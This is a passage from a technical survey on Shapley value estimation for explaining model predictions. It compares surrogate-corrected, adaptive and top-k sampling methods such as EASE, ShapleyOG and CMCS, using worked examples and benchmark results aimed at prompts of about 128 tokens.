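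The gap widens with the budget, in some cases to several orders of magnitude, because more data improve both the surrogate and the correction. A linear surrogate stops improving once it has found the best linear fit. We can infer little about long texts from the largest budgets, because for the two smallest datasets 640n is more than the total number of coalitions.

Witter and colleagues report that the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets. They also report that ProxySPEX, a related tree-based method, beats KernelSHAP with up to about five calls per player. Trees probably do worse with few samples because they need many splits to represent even a simple sum over a hundred tokens, while a linear function needs only one coefficient per token. For a 128-token text, 10n is 1,280 calls and 40n is 5,120. A user with 2,000 calls would be near the lower end of the tested range,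 where Leverage SHAP seems the safer choice.

The theoretical guarantee is too loose to help with this decision. With k parts and n players, it requires at least k²n/(εδ) calls to ensure with probability 1 − δ that the squared error, summed over the players, stays below ε times the average variance bound of a single draw. For ten parts, a probability of 95% and ε = 1, that is 2,000 calls per player. The expected error at this budget should be far below the bound, because the proof combines a worst case for each of the ten parts.

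### One leading error term for most estimators

Regression MSR chooses its surrogate openly. According to Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, most other estimators contain a surrogate too, even if their formulas never mention one. For m independent coalitions, the error of each is

average over the draws of { [v(S) − f(S)] × wᵢ(S) / D(S) − φᵢ(v − f) } + remainder

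where the remainder shrinks faster than the average. Two estimators with the same f and D therefore have the same MSE when m is large, however different their procedures look. These are the implied surrogates:

| Estimator | Surrogate f in the leading error term |
|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse, unbiased KernelSHAP | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Best additive fit to all coalitions under KernelSHAP's weights |
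| PolySHAP | Best fit with interactions |
| Stratified SVARM | Average value of the coalitions in each stratum |
| Regression MSR | Whatever function the user fits |

In the running game, KernelSHAP's implied surrogate is 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃. With this surrogate, and with the six coalitions of one or two tokens drawn with equal probability, the formula gives a variance of 124/B summed over the tokens, which matches the section on KernelSHAP. With f = 0 it gives 50.3/B, which matches the unbiased version.

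So without pairing, KernelSHAP's surrogate is worse than using no surrogate in this game. It must match v for the empty and the full text, which makes it too high for all six coalitions that the sampler can draw. An additive function without this requirement, f = −4/3 + 4x₁ + 3x₂, is off by at most 4/3 on those coalitions and lowers the total to 5.3/B. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that a surrogate chosen for another purpose does not necessarily minimise the error of the Shapley values, so an estimator should choose both f and D to make the leading term small.

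### The best coalitions to draw

For a single token and a fixed surrogate, only one part of the variance depends on D:

Σ over all S of wᵢ(S)² [v(S) − f(S)]² / D(S)

The argument behind Neyman allocation applies again. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one coalition to another brings no gain, so wᵢ(S)² [v(S) − f(S)]² / D(S)² is the same for every coalition. Therefore

D(S) is proportional to |wᵢ(S)| × |v(S) − f(S)|

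The sampler should draw a coalition more often if it counts for more in the Shapley value and if the surrogate is further off.

Neyman's rule is a special case of this result. Suppose all coalitions in a stratum have the same weight and must share one drawing probability. The best total probability for the stratum is then its weight times the root mean square of its residuals. If f is the stratum's average value, this root mean square is the standard deviation, as in Neyman's rule. A better surrogate replaces the standard deviation with the smaller variation that the surrogate leaves unexplained.

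For token 1 in the running game, one draw from the six coalitions has these variances:

| Surrogate | Equal probabilities | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ (KernelSHAP) | 46.7 | 36.0 |
| −4/3 + 4x₁ + 3x₂ | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With the good surrogate, choosing the coalitions well hardly matters. A program can't use the exact rule, because it would need to know all the residuals before drawing any coalitions. The best distribution also usually differs from one token to another. For all tokens together, the rule replaces the factor |wᵢ(S)| with the square root of the sum of wᵢ(S)² over the tokens.

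### EASE

Liu and colleagues turn this into a practical method, the Efficiency-Aware Surrogate-adjusted Estimator (EASE). It gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability, so it has to learn only n + 1 numbers instead of 2ⁿ. It works in two stages:

1. Spend 20% of the budget on a pilot sample from a standard distribution. Fit a surrogate, use its residuals to update the probability of each size, and repeat both steps three times on the same data.
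2. Draw the remaining coalitions from the learned distribution. Split them into two halves, fit a surrogate on each half and correct it on the other, as in Regression MSR.

The program also reuses the pilot sample in the final estimate. Using between 10% and 40% of the budget for the pilot gave similar results.

EASE also fits the surrogate differently from Regression MSR, which minimises the plain squared residual over the sampled coalitions. EASE minimises the estimated variance of the leading error term, so it gives more weight to residuals on coalitions with a large ratio wᵢ(S)/D(S) and no weight to a residual that only shifts every draw by the same amount.

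The approach assumes that the leading term dominates the remainder, which requires enough calls. Liu and colleagues prove that the relative error of the approximation stays below ε with on the order of n log² n / ε² calls for Stratified SVARM and Leverage SHAP, and n log⁴ n / ε² for KernelSHAP. The proof assumes that the coalition values have a fixed bound and that the leading error doesn't vanish. For 128 tokens, n log² n is about 3,000 and n log⁴ n about 71,000. Because the constants are unknown, these figures show how the requirement grows with text length but can't serve as thresholds for a particular text. For an estimator with a fixed explicit surrogate, the remainder is zero and the formula is exact with any number of calls.

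Liu and colleagues tested EASE on artificial games with 40 players. Each game had all single effects and two-way interactions, plus 1,600 random interactions of 3 to 40 players. They compared EASE with Regression MSR, PolySHAP and OFA, an estimator by Li and Yu that groups coalitions by size and membership. In each comparison both methods used the same type of surrogate, so only the fitting and the sampling differed. When single effects and pairs accounted for 25% of the variance in the coefficients, EASE had lower error than each of the three at every budget. Its lead over Regression MSR narrowed when that share rose to 50% and 75%, because a simple surrogate then left less for better sampling to reduce. The evidence is somewhat thin, since each setting used 10 runs on a single random game.

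EASE was also tested on six realistic problems, with up to 200 calls per player. Two tests measured how much each of the 50 US states' training data helped to predict incomes in Pennsylvania, one explained an image classifier with 16 patches, and three explained random forests with 30, 79 and 101 features. The simpler version of EASE, which uses an additive surrogate with two extra terms for coalition size, had the lowest error over most of the budget range in all six. Its lead was clear on the income and image tests but small over Regression MSR on the random forests. None of the tests used text.

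A more flexible surrogate that lets each player's effect vary with coalition size did better with 40 players, but the simple version did better with 80 and 160 because there were fewer calls per player to fit the extra coefficients. The simple version is therefore more promising for a long prompt. Its size terms seem useful there, since a model's output on a nearly empty text can differ greatly from the sum of small effects that an additive function predicts.

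### Choosing each coalition from the previous results

EASE changes its sampling distribution once and treats all coalitions of the same size alike. ShaplEIG, which Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, chooses each coalition individually, based on the values observed so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same approach much faster.

Both methods use a Gaussian process as the surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar coalitions have similar values. To measure similarity, it starts at 1 and multiplies by a factor βⱼ between 0 and 1 for every token j that is in only one of the two coalitions. In the running game, {1} and {1, 2} have a similarity of β₂, while {1} and {2, 3} have a similarity of β₁β₂β₃. The program learns the factors from the data.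 If a token has no effect, its factor should approach 1, so coalitions that differ only in irrelevant tokens count as nearly identical. With perfect factors, the running game padded to 128 tokens would again have only eight different coalitions.

Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for them. The next coalition is the one with the largest expected information gain, which is

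−½ log(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the uncertainty about the coalition's value that knowing the Shapley values would remove. A coalition with a well-known value is a poor choice, and so is one whose value depends mainly on things that don't affect the Shapley values. For fixed factors βⱼ, the gain does not depend on the values already measured. The method therefore adapts only through what it learns about the importance of each token.

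ShaplEIG updates the factors and scores thousands of candidate coalitions in every step, and a run of 2,048 calls took up to 23 hours of computation in addition to the calls. ShapleyOG shortens this in four ways:

- It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and models only the odd part of v. For fixed factors βⱼ, this gives exactly the same uncertainty about the Shapley values from half as many data points, which makes the most expensive matrix step up to eight times faster.
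- It relearns the factors only when the number of calls reaches a power of two.
- Between these points it updates the information gains instead of recalculating them.
- It computes the required Shapley sums as integrals over the inclusion probability q, the same idea as in Owen sampling but with fixed points that make the integral exact.

Together these changes made ShapleyOG 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG on 15 games, with 3% higher error on average. For crime data with 101 features, the computation time for 2,048 calls fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

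### When adaptive choice is worth the computation

Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods, including Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP, on the same 15 games, which had 13 to 111 players and covered language, image and tabular models. Over 30 runs per game, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget tested, from 256 to 8,192 calls. It matched the accuracy of the runner-up, OddSHAP, with as few as half the calls. On all five games with 64 or more players, it ranked first or tied for first at every budget.

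It did less well on some small games. On the only language game, film reviews with 14 players, its average rank was 2.9 with 256 calls and improved to 1.7 with 8,192. Rundel and colleagues don't know which properties of a game cause this. The only evidence on text comes from very short reviews, and the strongest results come from large tabular games.

ShapleyOG's own computation takes less than a minute for up to 1,024 model calls, about a minute for 2,048, a few minutes for 4,096 and around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 on the larger games. When a model call took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had a lower error than all competitors in the same total time. At 0.01 seconds per call, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy faster. Making 2,048 calls of 0.1 seconds each takes 205 seconds, and ShapleyOG's computation adds about 60, in which a competitor could make roughly 600 more calls. With 8,192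 such calls, the computation takes about as long as the calls.

For language models, the time per call should account for batching. A non-adaptive sampler can choose all its coalitions in advance and send, for example, 64 masked texts through the model at once. If this takes one second, the time per call is about 0.016 seconds. ShapleyOG chooses one pair at a time and needs the result before choosing the next, so in its published form it could process only two texts together. Adaptive choice is therefore most attractive when calls are slow or each one costs money, as with a commercial service that charges per token.

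ShapleyOG also reports the Shapley values of its surrogate without a sampled correction. With a correction, the main drawback of a poor surrogate is a smaller reduction in variance. If f leaves 90% of the weighted squared values unexplained, the variance falls by only about 10%, but the estimate stays unbiased. Without a correction, every error in the surrogate's Shapley values becomes an error in the result, and further calls help only as far as they improve the surrogate. The same applies to OddSHAP when it has fewer than ten calls per token and returns the values of its trees. ShapleyOG's estimates become exact once it has evaluated every coalition, but a long text has too many coalitions for that. Its stated uncertainty is reliable only if the assumed similarity between coalitions suits v.

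The correction from Regression MSR can't directly reuse ShapleyOG's coalitions, because it divides by the probability of drawing each one, and ShapleyOG picks its coalitions deterministically from a list of candidates. A user could set aside part of the budget for random coalitions and use them to correct the finished surrogate. But with few random coalitions, the correction could add more variance than the bias it removes, especially when the surrogate is already good.

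## Sampling to find only the most important players

The estimators so far try to estimate every Shapley value accurately, but many users only want to know which players matter most. A US lender that rejects a loan application, for example, has to give its main reasons, usually no more than four. The top-k problem is to find the k players with the largest Shapley values, whether or not the estimates are accurate. *Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) proposed using most of the sampling budget on players near the cut-off. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) introduced Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), which measures all players against the same coalition so that their estimates tend to share the same errors.

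### Why a ranking depends on differences

Let a and b be the estimates for two players. A sampler ranks the players wrongly when a − b has the wrong sign, so what matters is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

An error that raises two players' estimates equally doesn't change their order. The players are therefore easier to rank correctly when their estimates have positive covariance than when they have negative covariance. MSE depends only on the variance of each estimate, so two methods with the same MSE can differ in how well they rank players.

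In the running game, tokens 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 6 and 5, and each token's contributions have a variance of 20. If the sampler draws a separate coalition for each token, the covariance is zero and the difference between two contributions has a variance of 40. Permutation walks raise that variance to 72. The bonus for having both tokens present is added to the contribution of whichever comes later, so a high contribution from one goes with a low contribution from the other, and the covariance is −16.

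### One coalition for all players

Each round of CMCS has three steps:

1. Draw a size from 0 to n, with all sizes equally likely, then a random coalition S of that size, and evaluate it.
2. For each player outside S, evaluate S with that player added. For each player inside S, evaluate S with that player removed.
3. Use the change from v(S) as the player's marginal contribution, with the sign reversed for players that were removed.

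Suppose the sampler draws S = {1}, which has value 2. Removing token 1 gives 0, so token 1 contributes 2. Adding token 2 gives 7, so token 2 contributes 5. Adding token 3 changes nothing, so token 3 contributes 0. Because all the contributions share v(S), a round takes n + 1 calls for n contributions, compared with 2n for separate draws and about n for a permutation walk.

The average over many rounds is unbiased. Player i joins a coalition T of size t if the sampler draws either T itself or T with i added. Those two probabilities add up to

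1/[(n + 1) C(n, t)] + 1/[(n + 1) C(n, t + 1)] = 1/[n C(n − 1, t)]

which is the weight of T in the Shapley value.

If S contains both tokens 1 and 2, or neither, the difference between their contributions is the value of a coalition with token 1 minus the value of the same coalition with token 2 in its place. In the running game, this difference always equals the true gap of 1. In the remaining third of rounds, S contains only one of the two tokens, so they join different coalitions and the difference ranges from −9 to 11. Across all rounds, the covariance is 10.3 and the variance of the difference is 19.3.

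Here is what 60 calls achieve, using the normal approximation for the last column:

| Method | Variance for token 1 | Variance of the difference | Chance of ranking token 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 2.0 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Permutation walks | 1.0 | 3.6 | 30% |
| CMCS | 1.3 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Orders and their reverses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% |

CMCS estimates token 1 less accurately than permutation walks but ranks the two tokens more reliably. Reversed orders do better at both tasks because they cancel the two-way interaction completely. Kolpaczki and colleagues didn't include them in their experiments. Combining the two ideas, by using the complement of each S as a second reference coalition, would reduce the variance of the difference to 0.4 for the same 60 calls.

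CMCS has the advantage when many tokens must be present together. Suppose the value rises by c only when all r tokens in a group are present. The difference between the sampled contributions of two of these tokens then has a variance of 2c²/r in a permutation walk and 2c²/(r(r + 1)) in a round of CMCS, which is r + 1 times lower. With ten such tokens and c = 1, the variances are 0.2 and 0.018. Adding reversed orders only lowers 0.2 to 0.18 for the same number of walks. Kolpaczki and colleagues show that the covariance can be positive using a game of this type, in which only the full coalition has any value.

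They conjecture that the covariance is usually positive, since contributions often rise or fall together as the coalition grows. But it can be negative. Suppose token A adds 1 only when token C is present, and token B adds 1 only when C is absent. Both have a Shapley value of 1/2, but in every round of CMCS one adds 1 and the other adds 0. The variance of the difference between their contributions is therefore 1, compared with 0.67 for permutation walks and 0.5 for separate draws. In a text, a word that strengthens one phrase and weakens another could have this effect.

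### Directing samples to the cut-off

Plain CMCS still measures every player in every round, including those that clearly belong at the top or bottom. A multi-armed bandit algorithm instead decides after each sample which player to sample next. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier use one called Border Uncertainty Sampling, which sets a cut-off halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest estimates. It samples the player with the smallest product of distance from the cut-off and number of samples so far. For k = 1 in the running game, the cut-off is about 5.5. Tokens 1 and 2 are 0.5 away and token 3 is 3.5 away, so token 3 gets about one sample for every seven that each of tokens 1 and 2 gets. Each sample takes two calls and measures only one player, so the method gains nothing from sharing coalitions between players.

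Greedy CMCS combines both ideas. After a warm-up with all players, it looks at every pair made up of one player in the current top k and one outside it. From the rounds that measured both, it estimates the probability that they are in the wrong order:

Φ(−√M × d / s)

where M is the number of shared rounds, d the average lead of the higher player, s the standard deviation of the difference, and Φ the normal distribution function. The pair with the highest probability always takes part in the next round and the pair with the lowest never enters through its own draw. The others take part at random, more often if their order is less certain.

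After 16 rounds of the running game with typical results, the probability is 18% for tokens 1 and 2 and practically zero for tokens 1 and 3. The next round therefore measures only tokens 1 and 2, which takes three calls instead of four. In a text of 128 tokens, the same round would take three calls instead of 129.

CMCS@K uses the selection rule from *SHAP@k* (2023). It computes a confidence interval for each player and measures only the two players, one inside the top k and one outside, whose intervals overlap most. It can stop automatically once no overlap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.

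### Results on ten games

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the methods against exact Shapley values on ten games with 10 to 20 players, averaging the results over 1,000 runs at a range of budgets. In seven games, as in some of the tests of Adaptive SVARM, a coalition's value was the performance of a random forest trained on only the features in that coalition. The other three games, with 14 players each, explained single predictions for census incomes, an image and a film review.

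They use three measures of accuracy. Binary precision is 1 if the whole set is correct and 0 otherwise. Ratio precision is the share of correct players in the set. The inclusion-exclusion error measures how far the wrongly chosen or omitted players are from the cut-off value. If a program looks for the top two tokens of the running game and returns tokens 1 and 3, the binary precision is 0, the ratio precision is 0.5 and the inclusion-exclusion error is 5 − 2 = 3.

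To find where the gain came from, they started with separate draws and changed one thing at a time. Giving all players coalitions of the same size lowered the inclusion-exclusion error, and using the same coalition lowered it further. The largest improvement came from reusing v(S), which nearly doubles the number of contributions per call. Greedy selection then halved the error again at larger budgets.

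Comparing CMCS with permutation sampling isolates the effect of covariance best, because the two methods get almost the same number of contributions from each call. Their MSE was nearly equal, as the theory predicts, but CMCS had a clearly lower inclusion-exclusion error.

The results against stronger methods were mixed. With k = 3, Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K were mostly about as good as KernelSHAP. Stratified SVARM, run here without its usual exhaustive evaluation of the second-smallest and second-largest coalitions, beat them on the random forest games but not on single predictions. With a fixed budget and varying k, Greedy CMCS was often the best method when k was close to half the number of players.

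The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. In the direct comparison, Stratified SVARM and KernelSHAP were the two best methods on both MSE and the inclusion-exclusion error, but in opposite order. The CMCS variants had clearly higher MSE than these two but found the top players almost as well.

### What a guarantee costs

A separate test let the algorithms run until their stopping rule promised, with 99% probability, a top five with an inclusion-exclusion error of at most 0.0005. SamplingSHAP@K uses the same rule as CMCS@K but draws ordinary marginal contributions. These are the average numbers of calls in five of the ten games:

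| Game | Players | All coalitions | SamplingSHAP@K | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 22,327 |
| Bike sharing | 15 | 32,768 | 4,850 | 3,982 | 8,894 |
| Wine | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 29,913 | 34,265 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 1,024 | 3,723 | 2,976 | 4,593 |
| Film review | 14 | 16,384 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 447,252 |

CMCS@K needed the fewest calls in nine of the ten games, and 9% to 25% fewer than SamplingSHAP@K in all ten. But in six of the games, including the last three in the table, evaluating every coalition once would have taken fewer calls and given the exact answer. For the film review, CMCS@K needed 35 times as many calls as evaluating every coalition would have.

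The modest saving over SamplingSHAP@K probably comes from reusing v(S), which reduces the calls needed to measure two players from four to three. The stopping rule compares separate confidence intervals and ignores the covariance. For tokens 1 and 2 in the running game, separate intervals take about four times as many rounds to stop overlapping as a test on the difference would need. A stopping rule for CMCS should therefore use the variance of the differences.

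### Near-ties and many small effects

The number of samples needed to separate two players grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the minimum for a 5% error rate as

(1.96 / gap)² × (variance for one player + variance for the other)

With CMCS, the variance of the difference can replace the sum of the variances. Separating tokens 1 and 2 then takes about 75 rounds, or 300 calls. If token 2 alone were worth 1.9 instead of 1, the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.1 and the sampler would need about 29,700 calls, even though none of the variances would change.

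Near-ties are common in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 predictions of a neural network on the German credit data, running each explanation 50 times. For over a quarter of the inputs, they could not verify even the most important feature at a 5% error rate. Their StableSHAP algorithm, like Greedy CMCS, concentrates its samples on high-ranking features whose order is unclear.

Their tests assume that the estimates are independent. With permutation walks, this assumption would give the difference between tokens 1 and 2 a variance of 40 per order instead of 72, so a program would treat the ranking as settled too early. The program can avoid this by computing the difference within each order and taking the variance of those differences. With CMCS, assuming independence usually overestimates the variance, so the program may sample longer than necessary.

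If only two tokens compete for the last place, the sampler can compare them more directly. It draws a size from 0 to n − 2 and a random coalition of that size from the other tokens, then evaluates the coalition once with each contender added. The average difference equals the gap between their Shapley values. Each draw takes two calls, and in the running game every draw gives the correct answer of 1.

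The most important players are harder to identify when many players have small effects, because there are more contenders for the top places. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier simulated 100 players whose values were spaced 0.006 apart, with a variance of 0.005 for each contribution. By the formula above, separating the two players at the cut-off takes about 1,070 samples of each, but the largest budget was 1,000 samples shared among all 100 players. Their bandit algorithm still found a larger share of the top ten than uniform sampling did, though no allocation of that budget could have identified all ten reliably. In a second test, on random sums of interactions, which resemble the running game more closely, the algorithm did only slightly better than uniform sampling.

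An exact tie at the cut-off can also make a greedy sampler waste samples, because the probability of a wrong order never settles near zero. *SHAP@k* avoids this by accepting any player whose value is within ε of the k-th. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) presents RAMPART, a method that ranks features for a whole dataset by repeatedly discarding the lower half of the candidates. RAMPART's guarantee assumes no ties among the top k.

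### When the values matter too

The positive covariance that helps CMCS rank players also makes the sum of its estimates less accurate. In the running game, estimates from permutation walks always sum to exactly 13, whereas the sum after 15 rounds of CMCS has a standard error of 2.6. Greedy selection adds to the problem because tokens far from the cut-off may get few samples after the warm-up.

CMCS also looks for the largest signed values, so a word that strongly lowers a sentiment score would rank last despite its large effect. If we rank by absolute value instead, comparing a positive value with a negative one depends on the sum of the two estimates. The variance of that sum is Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b), so positive covariance makes the comparison noisier.

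A method with a low enough error can provide both the values and the order. In the running game padded to 128 tokens, paired KernelSHAP with B calls has a variance of about 18/B for each of tokens 1 and 2, so the variance of their difference can't exceed 72/B. Plain CMCS estimates that difference with a variance of about 2,500/B. Greedy CMCS could reach 58/B once it measured only those two tokens, but a warm-up of 30 rounds, the length chosen for CMCS@K, would first take 3,870 calls.

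## Inputs of a hundred or more tokens

In the padded running game, 125 of the 128 tokens do nothing, so its variances only suggest what happens in a real text of that length. Yang and colleagues measured real texts in 2023, when explanations of text classifiers typically used about 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. They explained two BERT classifiers. One judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and the other was trained on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They drew random samples of 500 texts, ran every setting with five random seeds, and compared the token rankings from each pair of runs:

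| Method | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared top-five tokens | Reviews: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top-five tokens | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 89 |
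| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 128 |

Yang and colleagues consider a correlation above 0.40 acceptable, but on the reviews even 2,000 samples gave a correlation just below that. With 200 samples, two runs shared on average only one of their top five tokens.

The best method depends on the measure. Permutation sampling ranked all the tokens of a review more consistently than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, but KernelSHAP's top five tokens matched more often between runs. The padded game has the same pattern. Walks make no error on tokens that don't interact, while KernelSHAP has some noise on every token but much less on the important ones. The measures favor different methods because a correlation over the whole ranking includes all the unimportant tokens, which the top five leaves out. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, KernelSHAP draws each coalition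 independently, without its complement, so pairing the two might have improved its results considerably.

If a call took equally long in both methods, the running times imply that each of the 25 orders used about 480 calls on the reviews and 460 on MNLI. But MNLI's sentence pairs usually have only a few dozen tokens. The program may have stepped through padding tokens as well, up to BERT's limit of 512 tokens. If it did, permutation sampling without the padding could be much faster than the table suggests.

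### Why longer texts are less stable

Rankings became less stable as texts grew longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a longer text contains more phrases and that each one is less likely to appear in a sample. The second part doesn't fit KernelSHAP's sampling distribution, in which two given tokens appear together in 36% of coalitions for a 20-token text and 41% for a 128-token text.

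However, the share of coalitions that contain exactly one of the two tokens falls from 28% to 18%, and only these coalitions help to tell the tokens apart. The regression also has to estimate 128 coefficients instead of 20 from the same number of samples. Longer texts probably also contain more tokens with nearly equal values, and small errors can change their order.

On the reviews, the mean squared difference between KernelSHAP runs was 0.00 with 25 samples, 0.82 with 200 and 0.03 with 2,000. Having too few samples for the number of coefficients may also explain why the difference was largest at 200. With fewer samples than tokens, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and regression software often returns the set with the smallest coefficients. With about as many samples as tokens, only one set fits, and it also fits the random variation in the sample. For a 128-token text,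 150 or 200 calls can therefore give worse values than 25, though neither is enough.

### Predicting Shapley values without sampling

Yang and colleagues avoided sampling for each new text by training a second BERT model to predict the Shapley value of every token. They trained it to minimise squared error against values estimated by permutation sampling with 25 orders. It was already accurate with 5,000 training texts. A prediction took less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

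Spreading the computation over many explanations in this way is called amortisation. Computing 5,000 training targets at 184 seconds per text takes about 255 hours on one graphics card, and a different classifier needs a new set. The method is therefore more useful for a service that explains many thousands of predictions from one model than for a single long prompt.

The predictions are the same in every run, so their rank correlation between runs is always 1. They can still be wrong, because the model replaces random error with a fixed error that can't be detected by repeating the run. Noise in the targets does less harm, because the squared error is smallest at the average target and unbiased sampling errors tend to cancel over the training set. Yang and colleagues also combined the predictions with permutation sampling on the text being explained, which improved accuracy when more computation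 was available.

Later methods were designed to get more information from each call. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for language models, assumes that a few interactions explain most of a model's output. It searches for them among the Fourier terms described in the section on KernelSHAP. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues introduced the same year, finds them by fitting decision trees to the sampled coalitions. Both methods search for interactions, so good results from them on a long prompt would not show how much variance stratification or pairing removes on that prompt.

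### What 2,000 calls cover

Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the program has stored the values of the empty and the full text. One order then takes 127 further calls, and an order with its reverse takes 254. A budget of 2,000 calls covers 15 orders or 7 reversed pairs. In the padded running game, this gives the following standard errors for token 1, which has a Shapley value of 6:

| Method | What 2,000 calls cover | Standard error for token 1 |
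|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | 15 orders | 1.15 |
| Orders and their reverses | 7 pairs of orders | 0.53 |
| KernelSHAP with complementary pairs | 999 pairs of coalitions | about 0.10 |

A program would rank token 2 above token 1 in about a third of runs with 15 independent orders, and in one run out of eight with 7 reversed pairs.

Some methods use most or all of this budget before they start to adapt. The pilot for Neyman allocation over positions would take about 64,500 calls. Stratified SVARM needs roughly 1,530 calls for its exact strata and warm-up, which leaves 470 for everything else.

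Yang and colleagues' results also allow a rough forecast for real text. If the errors of two runs are independent, the correlation between the runs is

S / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the true values across the tokens and N is the error variance of one run. N is inversely proportional to the number of orders. A correlation of 0.84 with 25 orders implies that N is 0.19 times S, so with 15 orders it would be 0.32 times S and the correlation would be 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the MNLI classifier. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.) Plain permutation sampling with 2,000 calls could therefore give a fairly stable overall ranking of a 128-token text. It would not be reliable enough to separate neighbouring tokens.

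### Benchmarks with a hundred players

To measure the error of an estimate, one needs the true Shapley values, and nobody can evaluate 2¹²⁸ coalitions of a text. Exact values are available for decision trees with any number of features, which is why large benchmark games are almost always tabular, while the language games have about 14 tokens. Fumagalli and colleagues tested both kinds at roughly 100 calls per player. Their largest game, Crime, explains predictions of crime rates from 101 features, with 11,126 calls. Their only language game uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 14-token excerpts from film reviews, with 1,440 calls. These are the MSEs over 30 predictions:

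| Method | Crime, mean | Crime, median | DistilBERT, mean, in hundred-thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse | 36 | 24 | 75 |
| SVARM | 15 | 7.2 | 37 |
| Trees without a correction | 5.3 | 3.5 | 36 |
| Permutation sampling | 2.7 | 1.2 | 62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.75 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Regression MSR | 0.56 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| OddSHAP | 0.13 | 0.084 | 4.6 |

On Crime, permutation sampling's mean error is 21 times OddSHAP's, and it would need about 230,000 calls to match OddSHAP. A few difficult predictions strongly affect the means, and Leverage SHAP does better than Regression MSR when they are compared by median error. OddSHAP has the lowest error by both measures. On the short reviews, Regression MSR has the lowest error.

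The row for uncorrected trees amounts to using ProxySPEX directly as a Shapley estimator, with all the interactions it finds. On Crime, this estimator does worse than permutation sampling. Regression MSR uses the same kind of trees but adds a sampled correction, and its error is 9 times lower on Crime and 12 times lower on the reviews. For a long prompt, it therefore seems unwise to report a surrogate's Shapley values without a correction, even if the surrogate predicts the model's outputs well.

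SVARM has more than five times the error of permutation sampling on Crime, but 40% less on the reviews. This is probably because many features of Crime have large effects of their own, which add noise to SVARM but cancel in permutation walks. In a short review, more of the output depends on combinations of words. The number of players can't explain the difference, since an order takes more calls in a larger game, which should help SVARM. Long texts could resemble either game, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the two methods is better for them. The three regression-based methods at the bottom of the table beat both methods in both games.

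### Whether the permutation baseline used reversed orders

Fumagalli and colleagues cite Castro's plain version for their permutation baseline. In the caption of their main comparison, they say the estimators use paired sampling, but they don't explain whether this applies to the orders. If the orders were independent, permutation sampling can do better than the table shows.

Pairing each order with its reverse multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a player's two contributions. On Crime, ρ would have to be about −0.72 to match Leverage SHAP and about −0.95 to match OddSHAP. These values are possible, since Jansma's climate model had a correlation of about −0.98. On the reviews, reversed orders would beat SVARM at any correlation below −0.4, and the ranking of the two methods would then no longer switch.

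### How far the tabular results apply to text

One method in the same benchmark shows why relying on tabular results is risky. Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a fixed list of coalitions that gives good estimates if interactions of five or more players are zero. Its error was 6.6 times lower than OddSHAP's on breast cancer data but 35 times higher on the film reviews, where it was also more than twice that of maximum sample reuse.

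This is probably because interactions beyond order five matter in the neural networks but hardly at all in the tree models. Fumagalli and colleagues measured these interactions by applying SPEX to 100,000 coalitions. Reversed orders and regressions with a limited number of terms also handle such interactions poorly, so the large gains on tabular data may be smaller on text.

The results of Rundel and colleagues, which come closest to the 2,000-call budget, have the same problem. ShapleyOG led with 2,048 calls on Crime and on a medical game with 111 players. That is 18 to 20 calls per player, compared with 16 for the 128-token text, but both games are tabular.

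Shapley values can at least be estimated for longer prompts. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a game with 1,024 players, where a faster approximation cut one of the slowest calculations from 12 minutes to 14 seconds without changing the results. ShapleyOG's starting design includes each player alone and every coalition that lacks one player, which takes 258 calls for 128 players and 2,050 for 1,024. They leave open whether ShapleyOG remains more accurate than other methods in games with 1,024 players.

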